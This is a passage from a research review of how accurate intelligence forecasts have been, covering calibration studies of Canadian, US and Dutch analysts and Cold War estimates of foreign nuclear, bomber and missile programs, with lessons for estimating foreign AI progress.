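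Senior analysts, usually those with more than four years in the unit, were better than junior analysts at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. For a random pair of one event that happened and one that did not, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the event that happened about 95% of the time, compared with about 91% for junior analysts. The two groups were equally underconfident.

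In their later, larger study, Mandel and Barnes translated the analysts' verbal forecasts into numbers where they could. These forecasts were again well calibrated overall, with good discrimination and some underconfidence. In a 2021 review of about a decade of this Canadian research, Mandel and Irwin reported the same pattern whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers themselves. They also found that much of the accuracy disappears when readers supply their own meanings for the words, so a minister who reads "likely" may be working with a worse forecast than the analyst made.

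All of this evidence comes from one small assessment staff in one government. It shows that intelligence analysts can forecast well and err toward caution, but not that they usually do.

### US reports and a classified prediction market

The best evidence on US analysts is the 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, which scored forecasts on 99 questions drawn from reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report gave the agreed view of analysts from several agencies. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports inferred probabilities from them, although only two or three did so for most questions. Several hundred officials regularly took part in a prediction market on the same questions, which ran on a classified network.

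The inferred probabilities missed the outcome (0 or 1) by 0.416 on average and the market's probabilities missed by 0.302, so the market was 0.114 closer on average. It was closer on 69 of the 99 questions.

The traders had an advantage because the questions went up on the market weeks or months after the reports came out, but later news explains at most some of the gap. If later news explained it, the market's lead should have grown with the delay. Stastny and Lehner found that the lead shrank, from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for delays of more than 50 days. When they asked the readers to adjust their inferred numbers for current events, the average error fell only to 0.394.

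Neither the reports nor the market did well on calibration.

| Probability | Reports: questions | Reports: share that happened | Market: questions | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

With each group of forecasts counted at its midpoint, the reports as readers understood them implied that about 43 of the 99 events would happen, and the market implied about 35. Only 18 did. Someone who knew that rate in advance and answered 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, better than the market's 0.188 or the reports' 0.252. Overestimating how many events will happen is different from overconfidence. Events rated 20–40% likely in the reports almost never happened, so those forecasts were underconfident,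 while forecasts of 60–80% were much too high and therefore overconfident. These two errors partly cancel on the signed index, which shows the reports as only slightly overconfident, at about +0.05.

The main objection came from David Mandel, the coauthor of the Canadian studies. The readers had given their own forecast for each question before reading the report and inferring its forecast. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found a correlation of 0.52 between the two sets of forecasts and argued that the readers had largely substituted their own views for the report's. On his account, the study had compared the market with five analysts working alone. He also found that the five had done as well as the market. Their own forecasts scored 0.194 before reading and 0.150 when revised afterward. The revised score was slightly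 better than the market's, though that difference could be chance.

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same events will correlate even if neither influences the other. For example, anyone's guesses about Toronto's monthly temperatures will resemble a weather website's forecast, because both are higher in summer. To isolate the readers' bias, they compared each reader's inferred numbers with the personal forecasts of other readers, which could not have influenced them. On average, the inferred numbers had a correlation of 0.43 with the reader's own forecasts and 0.26 with other readers' forecasts. The difference between the squares of these correlations is about 12%, their rough estimate of the share of variation in the inferred numbers that came from the readers' own views. They added that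 they had set out to measure how readers understood the reports, whatever the writers had meant.

The reply answers most of the objection about bias. The informed readers' own forecasts were also more accurate than the numbers they inferred from the reports, so if their own views influenced those numbers, the reports should have looked better than they were. Mandel's other finding is more damaging. Five people working alone matched the market, so the study gives little reason to attribute the market's lead to the crowd. The traders also chose their own questions, which analysts rarely can.

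The lost accuracy may reflect poor judgment or good judgment expressed in vague words, and the study can't show which. Mandel and Irwin found that readers interpret such words for themselves, which makes vague writing a serious possibility.

### Dutch trainees

In a Dutch study, *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) scored reports that trainees wrote from open sources during a four-week course for military intelligence analysts. Many of the 248 reports they recovered only described a situation, and after further exclusions 105 contained a forecast that they could check. They converted the trainees' probability words to numbers using the midpoints of the Dutch armed forces' own scale.

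The trainees' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.185, not much better than always giving the base rate, and explained about 24% of the variation in outcomes. The trainees were wrong more often about events they thought probable, about 44% of which did not happen, than about events they thought improbable, about 6% of which did. They gave even odds in 25 reports, and only 28% of those events happened.

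Manger and van der Weide wanted to learn whether careful work produces accurate forecasts. Two raters scored the reports on seven of the Directive 203 standards, such as explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing clearly. The reports averaged 8.2 out of 21 points. Reports with higher scores tended to have better Brier scores, but the rank correlation was only −0.36, and four of the seven standards, including the treatment of sources and of alternatives, had no clear relation to the Brier score. The link was stronger when Manger and van der Weide left out the even-odds forecasts and compared successes with failures.

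Even this modest link may be overstated, because the raters read the reports after the forecast deadlines had passed, and it is easy to find an argument convincing when its conclusion has come true. That a report is well sourced and weighs alternatives is not enough reason to trust its probabilities.

### Officials answering a survey

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) contains by far the largest set of scored judgments: 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty countries, all NATO members or partners. The officials took the survey between 2015 and 2023 as students at the US National War College, NATO's defense college, and military schools in Canada and Norway. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. More than 90% of most classes took part, so the sample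 isn't limited to people who like forecasting.

Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials rated 80% likely to be true were true 55% of the time. The figure was 57% for statements rated at 90% and 62% for those rated at 95%. When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Forecasts that volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the US government's forecasting tournament, made at 95% came true about 85% of the time. Paid online workers who took one of the officials' surveys did about as badly as the officials.

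The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of participants scored worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% to everything. About 16% scored worse than would be expected from answering with random numbers. Participants did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than that knowledge helped. Almost all (96%) would have scored better had they been less certain on every answer.

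Officials also tended to believe the statements they were shown. Statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points, while those they rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, a gap of 33 points. To check that the wording had not caused this, Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. Half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to at most 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110% on average, and they exceeded 100% on 244 of them.

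That is about five points too many per statement. The gaps of 33 and 22 points imply almost the same figure, because officials would produce those gaps if they were about 27 points overconfident in both directions and also added five or six points to every estimate. False positives were the more common error, but overconfidence in both directions contributed far more to the officials' inaccuracy.

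Officials were also overconfident when they chose from a list of standard phrases instead of giving numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and those to which they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. They were even more overconfident in the 2,546 judgments about future events than in those about the present.

The large number of judgments overstates the evidence because many officials answered the same questions. If a hundred officials say 90% to the same false statement, they produce a hundred misses from one fact. Reissued estimates of the Soviet bomb count as one miss for the same reason. The study still used more than 250 different questions, which is a good number, and the pattern held in all 19 classes and in almost every group of questions that Friedman tried. The result for forecasts is less certain because it rests on far fewer separate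 events.

Friedman says that respondents gave quick, intuitive answers to survey questions such as whether Saudi Arabia exports more oil than all other countries combined. He argues that these intuitions matter anyway, because first impressions anchor later analysis and because senior officials often make decisions without a careful estimate.

### Why the results disagree

The table ranks the groups by how often their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The figures for the US reports and the market leave out forecasts between 40% and 60%, and the Dutch figure leaves out forecasts of even odds.

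| Group | On the right side of 50% | Brier score | Score for always giving the base rate | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian reports | 94% | 0.074 | 0.24 | underconfidence |
| US prediction market | 82% | 0.188 | about 0.15 | false positives |
| Dutch trainees | about 79% | 0.185 | about 0.2 | false positives |
| US reports, as read | 70% | 0.252 | about 0.15 | false positives |
| Officials in the survey | 57% on answers of 90%, 68% on answers of 10% | 0.280 | at most 0.25 | overconfidence |

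Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that 59% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year, whereas the experts in Tetlock's earlier study did worst on questions that often ran five years or more. This is a good reason not to compare the Canadian analysts with those experts. Differences in time horizon don't explain why the studies here disagree, though, because most of the US questions also closed within a year and most of the survey statements had no time horizon.

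In the Canadian data, forecasts of under six months were no better and no less underconfident than longer ones. That comparison stops at about a year, so it does not cover an estimate for 2030. In their long-range study, Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even at short range.

A Canadian forecast passed through a manager, and often through colleagues and other departments, before it reached a reader, whereas a survey answer took a few seconds and had no consequences. Friedman suggests that the Canadian analysts' organization may have overcorrected their natural overconfidence.

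Review can't be the whole explanation, though, because the US reports went through at least as much of it and still produced many false positives. Quick answers can also be underconfident. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a quiz on the populations of large cities, before and after a training course. They expected the analysts to be overconfident because they had no manager to answer to. But on true-or-false questions the analysts were underconfident, with average confidence over the two sittings 12 percentage points below the share they got right.

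The same analysts made the opposite error, overconfidence, on a different kind of question about the same subject. When asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing a city's population, they gave ranges that contained it only 56% of the time over the two sittings, and less often than that before the course. So the form of the question can reverse the direction of the error even when the people and the topic stay the same. None of these studies directly tested the effect of review, which would require comparing the same analysts' probabilities on the same questions before and after their managers saw them.

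Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts. Managers and clients shaped the topics, but within a topic an analyst could write about the events she understood and leave out the rest, or hedge with "could" and "might". One published example gives a 90% chance that distrust between a country and an armed group would keep them from forming a stronger alliance. An analyst who volunteers a claim like that usually has good grounds for it. In the survey, researchers chose the statements, and an official who knew nothing about Boko Haram still had to give a number. She could have said 50%, but many people evidently did not.

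The US evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Lehner and colleagues' 2012 study of published documents found calibration about as good as the Canadian analysts', with a calibration index of 0.018, against 0.016 for the Canadian reports and 0.097 for the reports that Stastny and Lehner used. Both US studies relied on readers' inferences, so that method alone does not cause poor calibration. Rewriting vague passages as precise questions did not cause it either. Stastny and Lehner left 28 questions in roughly the reports' own loose wording, and the average error on those was 0.427, against 0.412 on the precise ones. The remaining explanation is the choice of passages. The researchers looked for passages that would make a question with a clear answer, and if their invented example is typical, many of these were warnings about possibilities that analysts could not rule out, most of which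 don't come true.

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers also answered questions chosen by other people, but their errors were smaller than the survey's and their overconfidence was moderate. They had time to look things up and could revise their answers.

Tetlock and Mellers suspect that the Canadian questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires a probability of 90% or more for something that happened, or 10% or less for something that did not. Experts rated 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but they did so afterwards, and Tetlock and Mellers ask what they were harder than. Hindsight can badly mislead raters. A forecast that Chinese and Japanese forces would not clash fatally in the East China Sea looks easy once the deadline has passed quietly, even if one nervous junior officer could have started a fatal clash.

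Mandel and Barnes tested this explanation on the larger Canadian set. The headline judgments at the front of the reports scored as well as the rest, but they should have scored worse if easy forecasts had inflated the scores. Forecasts at 5% or below and at 95% or above, which ought to be the easiest, had worse discrimination than the less certain ones. These results are good evidence that the good scores don't depend on trivial forecasts. They can't show that the Canadian questions were as hard as anyone else's, because the test compares Canadian forecasts only with each other.

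The order in the table roughly fits the hard–easy effect. The group that was right most often was underconfident, and the group that was right least often was the most overconfident. The quiz fits too, since the analysts got 80% of the true-or-false questions right before the course. People's certainty seems to change much less than their knowledge from one set of questions to the next. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because anyone whose confidence stays near 75% will be underconfident on a quiz where she gets 94% right and overconfident on one where she gets 60% right.

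The harder Canadian forecasts were more underconfident, which is possible because even these were mostly right. Their discrimination score was about 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In that study, "harder" meant harder for people who knew the subject well.

Difficulty, meaning how little the forecaster knows about the question, therefore accounts for the direction of the errors better than the other possible explanations do. It overlaps heavily with the choice of question, because forecasters who pick their own questions pick ones they know about. No study here separates the two effects.

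**Incentives to warn.** In the written reports, events that forecasters judged fairly unlikely happened even less often than their estimates implied, and difficulty does not explain this pattern. It appeared in the US reports, where 1 in 29 events in the 20–40% group happened, among the Dutch trainees, and in the harder Canadian forecasts. Surveyed officials made the opposite error at the low end, where a third of the statements they rated at 10% were true.

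Tetlock and Mellers give a reason to expect this from people whose job is to write warnings. The Brier score penalizes a missed event and a false alarm equally, but an analyst's critics do not, and failing to foresee a war harms a career far more than predicting one that never comes. An analyst who knows this will hesitate to write "very unlikely" about a danger. The officials had no such reason to exaggerate. They probably gave false positives because it is easy to think of reasons why a statement might be true, which is roughly Friedman's explanation.

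### How much carries over to foreign technology

None of the forecasts described in detail in these studies is about when a foreign state would build or deploy a new technology. The published Canadian examples concern an offensive war and an alliance. Friedman's list includes statements about troop numbers, refugees, Britain's next prime minister and Finland's entry into NATO. The US reports covered more than thirty regions but are secret, so some may have dealt with weapons. Miller's study of US nuclear estimates is closer to the subject, and it found early overconfidence and later improvement.

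An estimate of a rival's AI timeline has little in common with the Canadian forecasts apart from the review process. A minister usually sets the question, the evidence is thin, the horizon is longer than a year and the answer is often a range of dates, the format in which Kelly and Mandel's analysts were most overconfident. Overconfidence is therefore a more reasonable starting assumption than underconfidence, but this inference rests on similarity to the task Kelly and Mandel studied. None of these studies shows how much to widen the range, and it would be a mistake to move AI probabilities toward the extremes because the Canadian analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes advise even other intelligence agencies not to apply that correction until they have studied their own forecasts.

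## Estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programs

Scholars have scored estimates of foreign nuclear weapons more thoroughly than estimates of any other strategic technology, but their findings seem to conflict. Miller found that US analysts in the late 1950s repeatedly predicted bombs that were never built. Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German intelligence and found that most of analysts' errors since the 1960s have been underestimates. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount found that American analysts overestimated far more often than they underestimated. Much of the conflict arises because these scholars scored different things.

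### Predicting who would seek the bomb

By 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and State Department officials wanted to know which countries would be next. US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on the question that June and six more by January 1966, usually looking ten years ahead. According to the National Security Archive's summary (2005), analysts in 1957 gave Japan an "even" chance of building a bomb, thought Sweden likely to acquire the capability, and were nearly certain that more countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade. The number did grow, with France, China and Israel all having weapons by mid-1967, but neither Japan nor Sweden built one.

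In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller checked 199 testable judgments from the seven estimates against other scholars' record of which states pursued the bomb and when. The judgments concern intentions, meaning whether a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would do so. Analysts rated the correct answer more likely than not in 78% of the judgments overall. They did so in 21 of 43 judgments from 1957 and 1958, and in 135 of 156 from 1960 to 1966.

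The calibration data in Miller's online appendix show how far off the early judgments were. The table gives the main groups and leaves out 15 judgments at other probabilities.

| Probability given | Happened, 1957–58 | Happened, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 29 of 31 (94%) |
| 95% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| 75% | 6 of 17 (35%) | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| 20–25% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 28 (21%) |
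| 0% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 35 (9%) |

In 1957–58, more than half of what analysts treated as certain did not happen. The officials in Friedman's survey did better, but were still wrong on more than a quarter of their certain answers. The Brier score for 1957–58 was 0.38, which is worse than the score for always answering 50%, and the signed confidence index was +0.36, which indicates extreme overconfidence. For 1960–66, the Brier score was 0.12 and the index was +0.03.

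The close match at 75% in the later period partly depends on the number that Miller attached to the analysts' words. If he had scored the same phrases at 67.5%, the midpoint of "likely" in Directive 203, the later analysts would look underconfident by about eight points. The early judgments missed by 40 points or more, so they would look poorly calibrated under any reasonable choice of number. Even the later analysts should have avoided complete certainty, because they were wrong about five of the 66 events that they called certain or ruled out completely.

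Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false positives. After allowing for differences among the countries, such as alliances, rivalries and nuclear energy programs, Miller found that judgments from the 1960s were 38 percentage points less likely to be false positives. The rate of false negatives barely changed. Analysts predicted that a country would seek the bomb in 32 of their 43 judgments in 1957–58, but in only a third of their judgments in the 1960s.

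The 43 early judgments are much weaker evidence than 43 independent judgments would be, because they come from only two estimates written a year apart. Analysts made at least two false predictions about each of seven countries (Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany). All seven were industrial countries on good terms with the United States, and most of the false predictions could have come from one mistaken belief, that a rich country able to build the bomb would want it. Analysts probably made one or two big misjudgments and applied them to many countries.

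The pattern holds under several checks. Accuracy rises from 49% to 83% with a different scholar's dates for each country's weapons program. Miller also scored a similar estimate from 1974, by which time the Non-Proliferation Treaty might have made weapons programs more secretive, and found 89% of its judgments correct. He left out estimates from 1982 and 1985 because their drafters had switched to a five-year horizon, making them a different kind of forecast.

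### Why the estimates improved

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. Much of his argument consists of ruling out other explanations.

The improvement is just as large when he compares each country only with itself, so a change in the list of countries can't explain it. Growing vagueness can't explain it either, since the share of vague judgments fell. Early analysts gave more specific time frames, but accounting for this only reduces the estimated improvement from 40 points to 35. Judgments with a time frame more specific than the default ten years were about 34 points less likely to be correct, other things equal.

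The accuracy of U.S. intelligence estimates rose from 56% in 1958 to 92% in September 1960. This was before President Kennedy, who cared more about nuclear proliferation than Eisenhower had, took office. It was also before January 1961, when an intelligence committee reviewed the late discovery of Israel's weapons program and called for more intelligence collection worldwide. The timing also counts against the 1963 test ban treaty as an explanation. Treaties would mainly have made it easier to predict that countries would abstain, but accuracy rose from 64% to 88% for predictions that a country would abstain and from 44% to 84% for predictions that it would go ahead.

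New people might have brought better judgment. Of the thirteen 1957 members of the Board of National Estimates, the group under Kent that supervised the NIEs, eight were still there in 1958 and eight in 1960. Miller concedes that the junior analysts may matter more, but nobody has a list of them.

The last possible explanation for the improvement in estimates is the Corona spy satellite, which the United States introduced in mid-1959. Corona photographed nuclear sites in China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, but estimates improved most for Western Europe and Japan. A photograph of a reactor is also weak evidence of whether a government wants a bomb.

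The direct evidence that the agencies learned comes from what they did after the 1958 estimate. The board that vetted the estimates reviewed it that October and found, among other things, that its sources on French plans were not good enough. The State Department asked embassies for more reporting, and the CIA wrote a study of the estimate's validity in 1960. Miller compared the countries that the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958 with the rest. Accuracy rose by about 70 points for the targets and by about 14 points for the other countries, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The Brier score for the targets fell from 0.52 to 0.065.

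This makes learning the best available explanation, with two reservations. First, the targets started with very poor scores, which left more room to improve, so some of the gain would probably have come without any special effort. Second, the ten-year periods in the 1957 and 1958 estimates did not end until 1967 and 1968, so analysts in 1960 could not yet have seen most of those forecasts fail. They could, however, learn by then how thin their evidence had been and what each government was planning. Better evidence may not always improve forecasts. Bollfrass (2022), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, compared American, British and West German judgments about India and Argentina and found that more information about intentions did not by itself make the judgments more accurate.

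Miller also thinks the later analysts were right mostly for good reasons. By 1960, they saw that doubts about American protection pushed West German leaders toward the bomb, while domestic opposition and fear of the Soviet reaction held them back. But they gave too much weight to treaty limits and did not mention American opposition until 1963. Throughout the 1960s, they also overestimated domestic opposition to nuclear weapons in Japan.

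### Judging how far a program has got

Bollfrass spent several years in government archives comparing American, British, West German and East German intelligence assessments from the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority, a political science publication, that American and British estimates of nuclear proliferation were correct well over 90% of the time, while those of the continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Among errors about progress, meaning how close a country is to a weapon, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Because that ratio counts only errors, it does not show that a typical American estimate is too low.

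The agencies differed in what they knew about Israel's nuclear program. Israel began building its reactor at Dimona with French help in the late 1950s, and the United States did not discover the project until the end of 1960. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, also by Bollfrass, describes what other governments knew. British analysts wrote in 1961 that Israel would be technically able to test a weapon in 1965, and in 1965 they moved the earliest possible date to the end of 1966. Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967, so the later British date was close. West German intelligence was still looking for proof of Israeli weapons in 1985, and East German spies relied on what they could learn from the West German government.

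American analysts were right about Israel at first but later changed their minds. In June 1963 they expected Israel to try to produce a weapon within several years unless outside pressure stopped it. In October 1964, as Burr describes, they wrote that its leaders "probably have not yet decided", although Prime Minister Ben-Gurion had made the basic decision in 1962. They also thought Israel lacked a plant for separating plutonium and would need about four years to build one and prepare a weapon that a bomber could carry, but Israel had a working weapon in less than three years.

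According to Bollfrass, analysts did worse on programs that were large and complex, produced nuclear energy, or imported a lot, even though imports ought to leave a trail. They did better where international inspectors were present. They also learned a good deal from formal commitments, particularly the restrictions a government refused to accept. A national AI effort is large, mixed with civilian industry, often dependent on imported chips, and has no inspectors. These patterns come only from nuclear programs, but if they carry over, AI will be one of the harder things to estimate.

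### Why US estimates look too high in another count

Montgomery and Mount studied sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of their work, they found that the United States had overestimated these programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. They blamed mainly policy, and to a lesser extent cultural, organizational and institutional biases. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that by 2010 Montgomery counted nine of the sixteen as overestimated, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

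Montgomery's main example of policy distorting intelligence is North Korea. During the 1990s, when Washington had some diplomatic contact with Pyongyang, American analysts thought the country was on track to produce a small number of bombs, probably from plutonium. After relations soured in the early 2000s, they warned that North Korea had also stepped up a uranium enrichment program. Montgomery considered this dubious and pointed out that the warnings became more ominous just as President Bush was placing North Korea in his "axis of evil".

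The timing is weak evidence of distortion, because new intelligence could have hardened both the policy and the estimates. Pakistan appeared to have passed centrifuge technology to North Korea in the late 1990s. In November 2010, a few months after Montgomery presented his findings, the North Koreans showed visiting American scientists a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. That makes North Korea a poor example of a threat that Washington imagined, though it does not prove that the 2002 warnings were accurate when analysts wrote them.

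The three sets of findings are more consistent than they seem. The judgments in Miller's study cover many countries that never had a serious weapons program, and about a country like Belgium an analyst can only be right or raise a false alarm. By the 1960s American analysts had mostly stopped predicting that such countries would build bombs. The remaining errors mostly concerned real programs, where secrecy makes it easy to miss things, which is why Bollfrass finds mainly underestimates.

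Montgomery and Mount also studied real programs, so their disagreement with Bollfrass is harder to dismiss. It is partly due to how they counted. Bollfrass counted estimates, while they gave each country a single verdict, so one bad period can make a country count as overestimated even if most estimates of its program were sound. Another reason is that several countries on their list, such as Libya and Iraq, tried and failed to build a bomb. When a program fails, any date analysts gave for its first bomb turns out to have been too early, however reasonable it was. The studies still disagree about North Korea, which Montgomery counts as overestimated and Bollfrass as underestimated.

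Bollfrass's larger count is the better guide to the routine work of American and British agencies. Montgomery and Mount's count is a reason to be more suspicious of estimates that suit existing government policy. Bollfrass partly agrees with them, since his work on India and Argentina found that agencies habitually inflated the danger only when they expected an arms race. American analysts writing about Chinese AI clearly expect one. An estimate of China's progress could therefore be biased in either direction, and the nuclear record does not show which error to correct for.

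### Dated forecasts and when the bombs came

Few estimates gave a date that can be checked. The table lists the main ones. As before, a negative error means the forecast was too late. The Soviet forecasts come from Steury and Houghton. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces the forecasts for China and India that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave Kennedy in February 1963.

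| Outcome | Forecast | Range stated | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test, August 1949 | Groves, 1945: twenty years | no | about −16 |
| | CIA, October 1946: between 1950 and 1953 | yes | −2.3 |
| | CIA, July 1948: most probably mid-1953 | earliest date only (mid-1950) | −3.8 |
| Chinese test, October 1964 | McNamara, February 1963: within a year | yes | +1.2 |
| | US agencies, August 1964: after the end of 1964 | no | −0.2 at best |
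| Indian test, May 1974 | McNamara, February 1963: in four to five years | yes | +6.8 |
| Iraq, 1991: war ended the program before it built a bomb | analysts had missed much of the program | not applicable | no date to compare |
| Iraq, 2002: no active program | US agencies, October 2002: 2007–2009, if Iraq made its own bomb material | yes | the bomb never came |
| North Korean test, October 2006 | US analysts, 1990s: on track for a small number of bombs | no date | none can be calculated |

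Four of these forecasts gave a full range, and none of the ranges contained the event. If they had been independent 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss all four less than once in five hundred times. But none of the forecasts came with a stated probability, and historians write about misses more than hits, so the table can't be used to estimate how often such ranges fail. It does show errors of two to seven years, in both directions, by people with access to secret intelligence.

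McNamara's table put the first test four to five years away for West Germany and India, five to six for Italy and Japan, two to three for Sweden and Israel, and one to two for Canada. Of these seven countries, only India is known to have tested, and Israel built weapons without announcing a test. The dates were mostly false positives as predictions, but they make more sense as estimates of how long each country would need if it decided to go ahead, because a separate column rated motivation, from "very low" for Canada to "moderate to high" for Israel and "high" for China. Read that way, the forecast for India was more accurate than it first appears. Lavoy says that India could have produced nuclear explosives a few years before 1974 if its government had ordered a crash program.

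Much of this was lost when the forecast became public. McNamara expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. In March 1963 Kennedy said publicly that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states by the 1970s, a figure that Lavoy traces to the same study. The new nuclear states by the end of 1973 were China and Israel.

The event being forecast can also be hard to define. In October 1964 the agencies judged the odds better than even that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years. The National Security Archive considers this premature, because India took almost ten years to decide on a test and longer to make usable weapons. Lavoy considers India to have already had a covert bomb program at the time of the estimate. Whether the analysts were right depends on whether the scorer counts a program, a test or a weapon.

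The two Iraqi cases show that learning from failure does not always improve estimates. After the 1991 war, inspectors found a large uranium enrichment effort that Western intelligence had mostly missed. Analysts who remembered this had good reason to suspect that Iraq was hiding another one, and they came to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, over the dissent of the State Department's intelligence bureau. American inspectors concluded after the invasion that Iraq had not tried to do so since 1991. After 1958 the agencies had collected more information about the countries they had misjudged, but by 2002 they had little fresh information from inside Iraq and relied heavily on their memory of the effort they had missed.

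### The missing ingredient

In several cases where analysts expected a weapon too late, they believed the rival lacked something it needed. For the Soviet Union this was uranium. Steury writes that CIA analysts took their figures for Soviet ore from prewar geological surveys and assumed that Western export restrictions were working. In June 1947 they called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb, assuming that the Soviets would move as fast as the Americans had. The Soviets tested a bomb four months before that date.

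Evidence against the uranium theory was already coming in. From late 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five. That was enough calcium to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the surveys allowed for. Wartime aerial photographs and shipping papers supported the engineer's reports. The analysts noted the calcium but decided that the Soviets did not have enough ore to use it, and they did not change their forecast date. Steury writes that between 1946 and 1949 the forecasts became "more precise but less accurate", because the analysts moved from a range of 1950–1953 toward a single date at its far end.

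U.S. analysts misjudged how the Soviets would make plutonium. A State Department official wrote in a note on the July 1949 estimate that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. He had not heard even low-grade rumors that they were getting graphite, the alternative. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the Soviets had chosen a graphite reactor. The same official wrote that the estimates deliberately assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly, because military planners wanted to be safe. Even with that assumption, the estimated date for a Soviet bomb was too late.

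In a Special National Intelligence Estimate of late August 1964, American analysts reported that a test site in western China could be ready in about two months. They still thought China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, because they did not believe it had enough bomb material. They were thinking of plutonium, but China made its first device from enriched uranium and exploded it on 16 October. Analysts thought Israel lacked the plutonium separation plant it needed for a bomb. In 1966 they judged that South Africa would need substantial outside help to get nuclear weapons, but it later built six.

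All four of these countries succeeded, so the cases can't show how often a missing ingredient stops a program. Montgomery also examines programs that failed. Libya and Iraq both had a lot of foreign help but neither built a bomb, and he argues that such help is often counterproductive. Analysts can overrate obstacles in capable countries and underrate them in weak ones.

Many forecasts of Chinese AI rest on a similar claim, that China cannot catch up by some date because it lacks enough advanced chips. The claim may be correct, but the nuclear cases are a reason to check it against evidence independent of the supply figures, as the calcium shipments were, and to ask what China would do if it had found another route. An analyst who treats the shortage as certain will tend to set the earliest plausible date too late.

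## Estimates of foreign missiles, aircraft and arsenals

Estimates of missiles, aircraft and warheads usually have to give a number as well as a date. US agencies have both overestimated and underestimated the numbers, sometimes in the same year. The longest record concerns the Soviet Union. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff compared the forecasts in declassified National Intelligence Estimates with the forces the Soviets later fielded.

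### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Between 1955 and 1957, US agencies projected that the Soviet Union would build 700 to 800 heavy bombers able to reach the United States. It never fielded more than 150, plus 50 equipped as tankers. In 1954 the agencies also forecast that the Soviet Union would have 850 tankers by 1959 to refuel smaller bombers in flight, but the Soviets acquired about 70. The projections came mainly from Air Force intelligence and caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". CIA analysts deflated the claim by 1958, after studying U-2 photographs of Soviet aircraft factories.

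During the same years, the agencies badly underestimated Soviet medium bombers, which could reach Europe and Asia. They expected the force to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. They repeated the mistake with medium-range missiles, forecasting 250 launchers in 1960 and raising the figure four times before the total reached 709. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival has one's own priorities. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, while Soviet planners had American bases and NATO armies close to their borders.

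The agencies' first forecasts of the Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) were good. Between 1954 and March 1957, by Garthoff's reading, they expected the first operational missiles in 1960–61, and a handful entered service at about that time. Abbot Smith scored the 1954 forecast as three years late because he used its date for series production. After the first Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik in 1957, the agencies began to expect the first missiles in 1958 or 1959 and to forecast a huge buildup.

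| NIE of | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | up to 700 by mid-1963 | no more than 209 |
| June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
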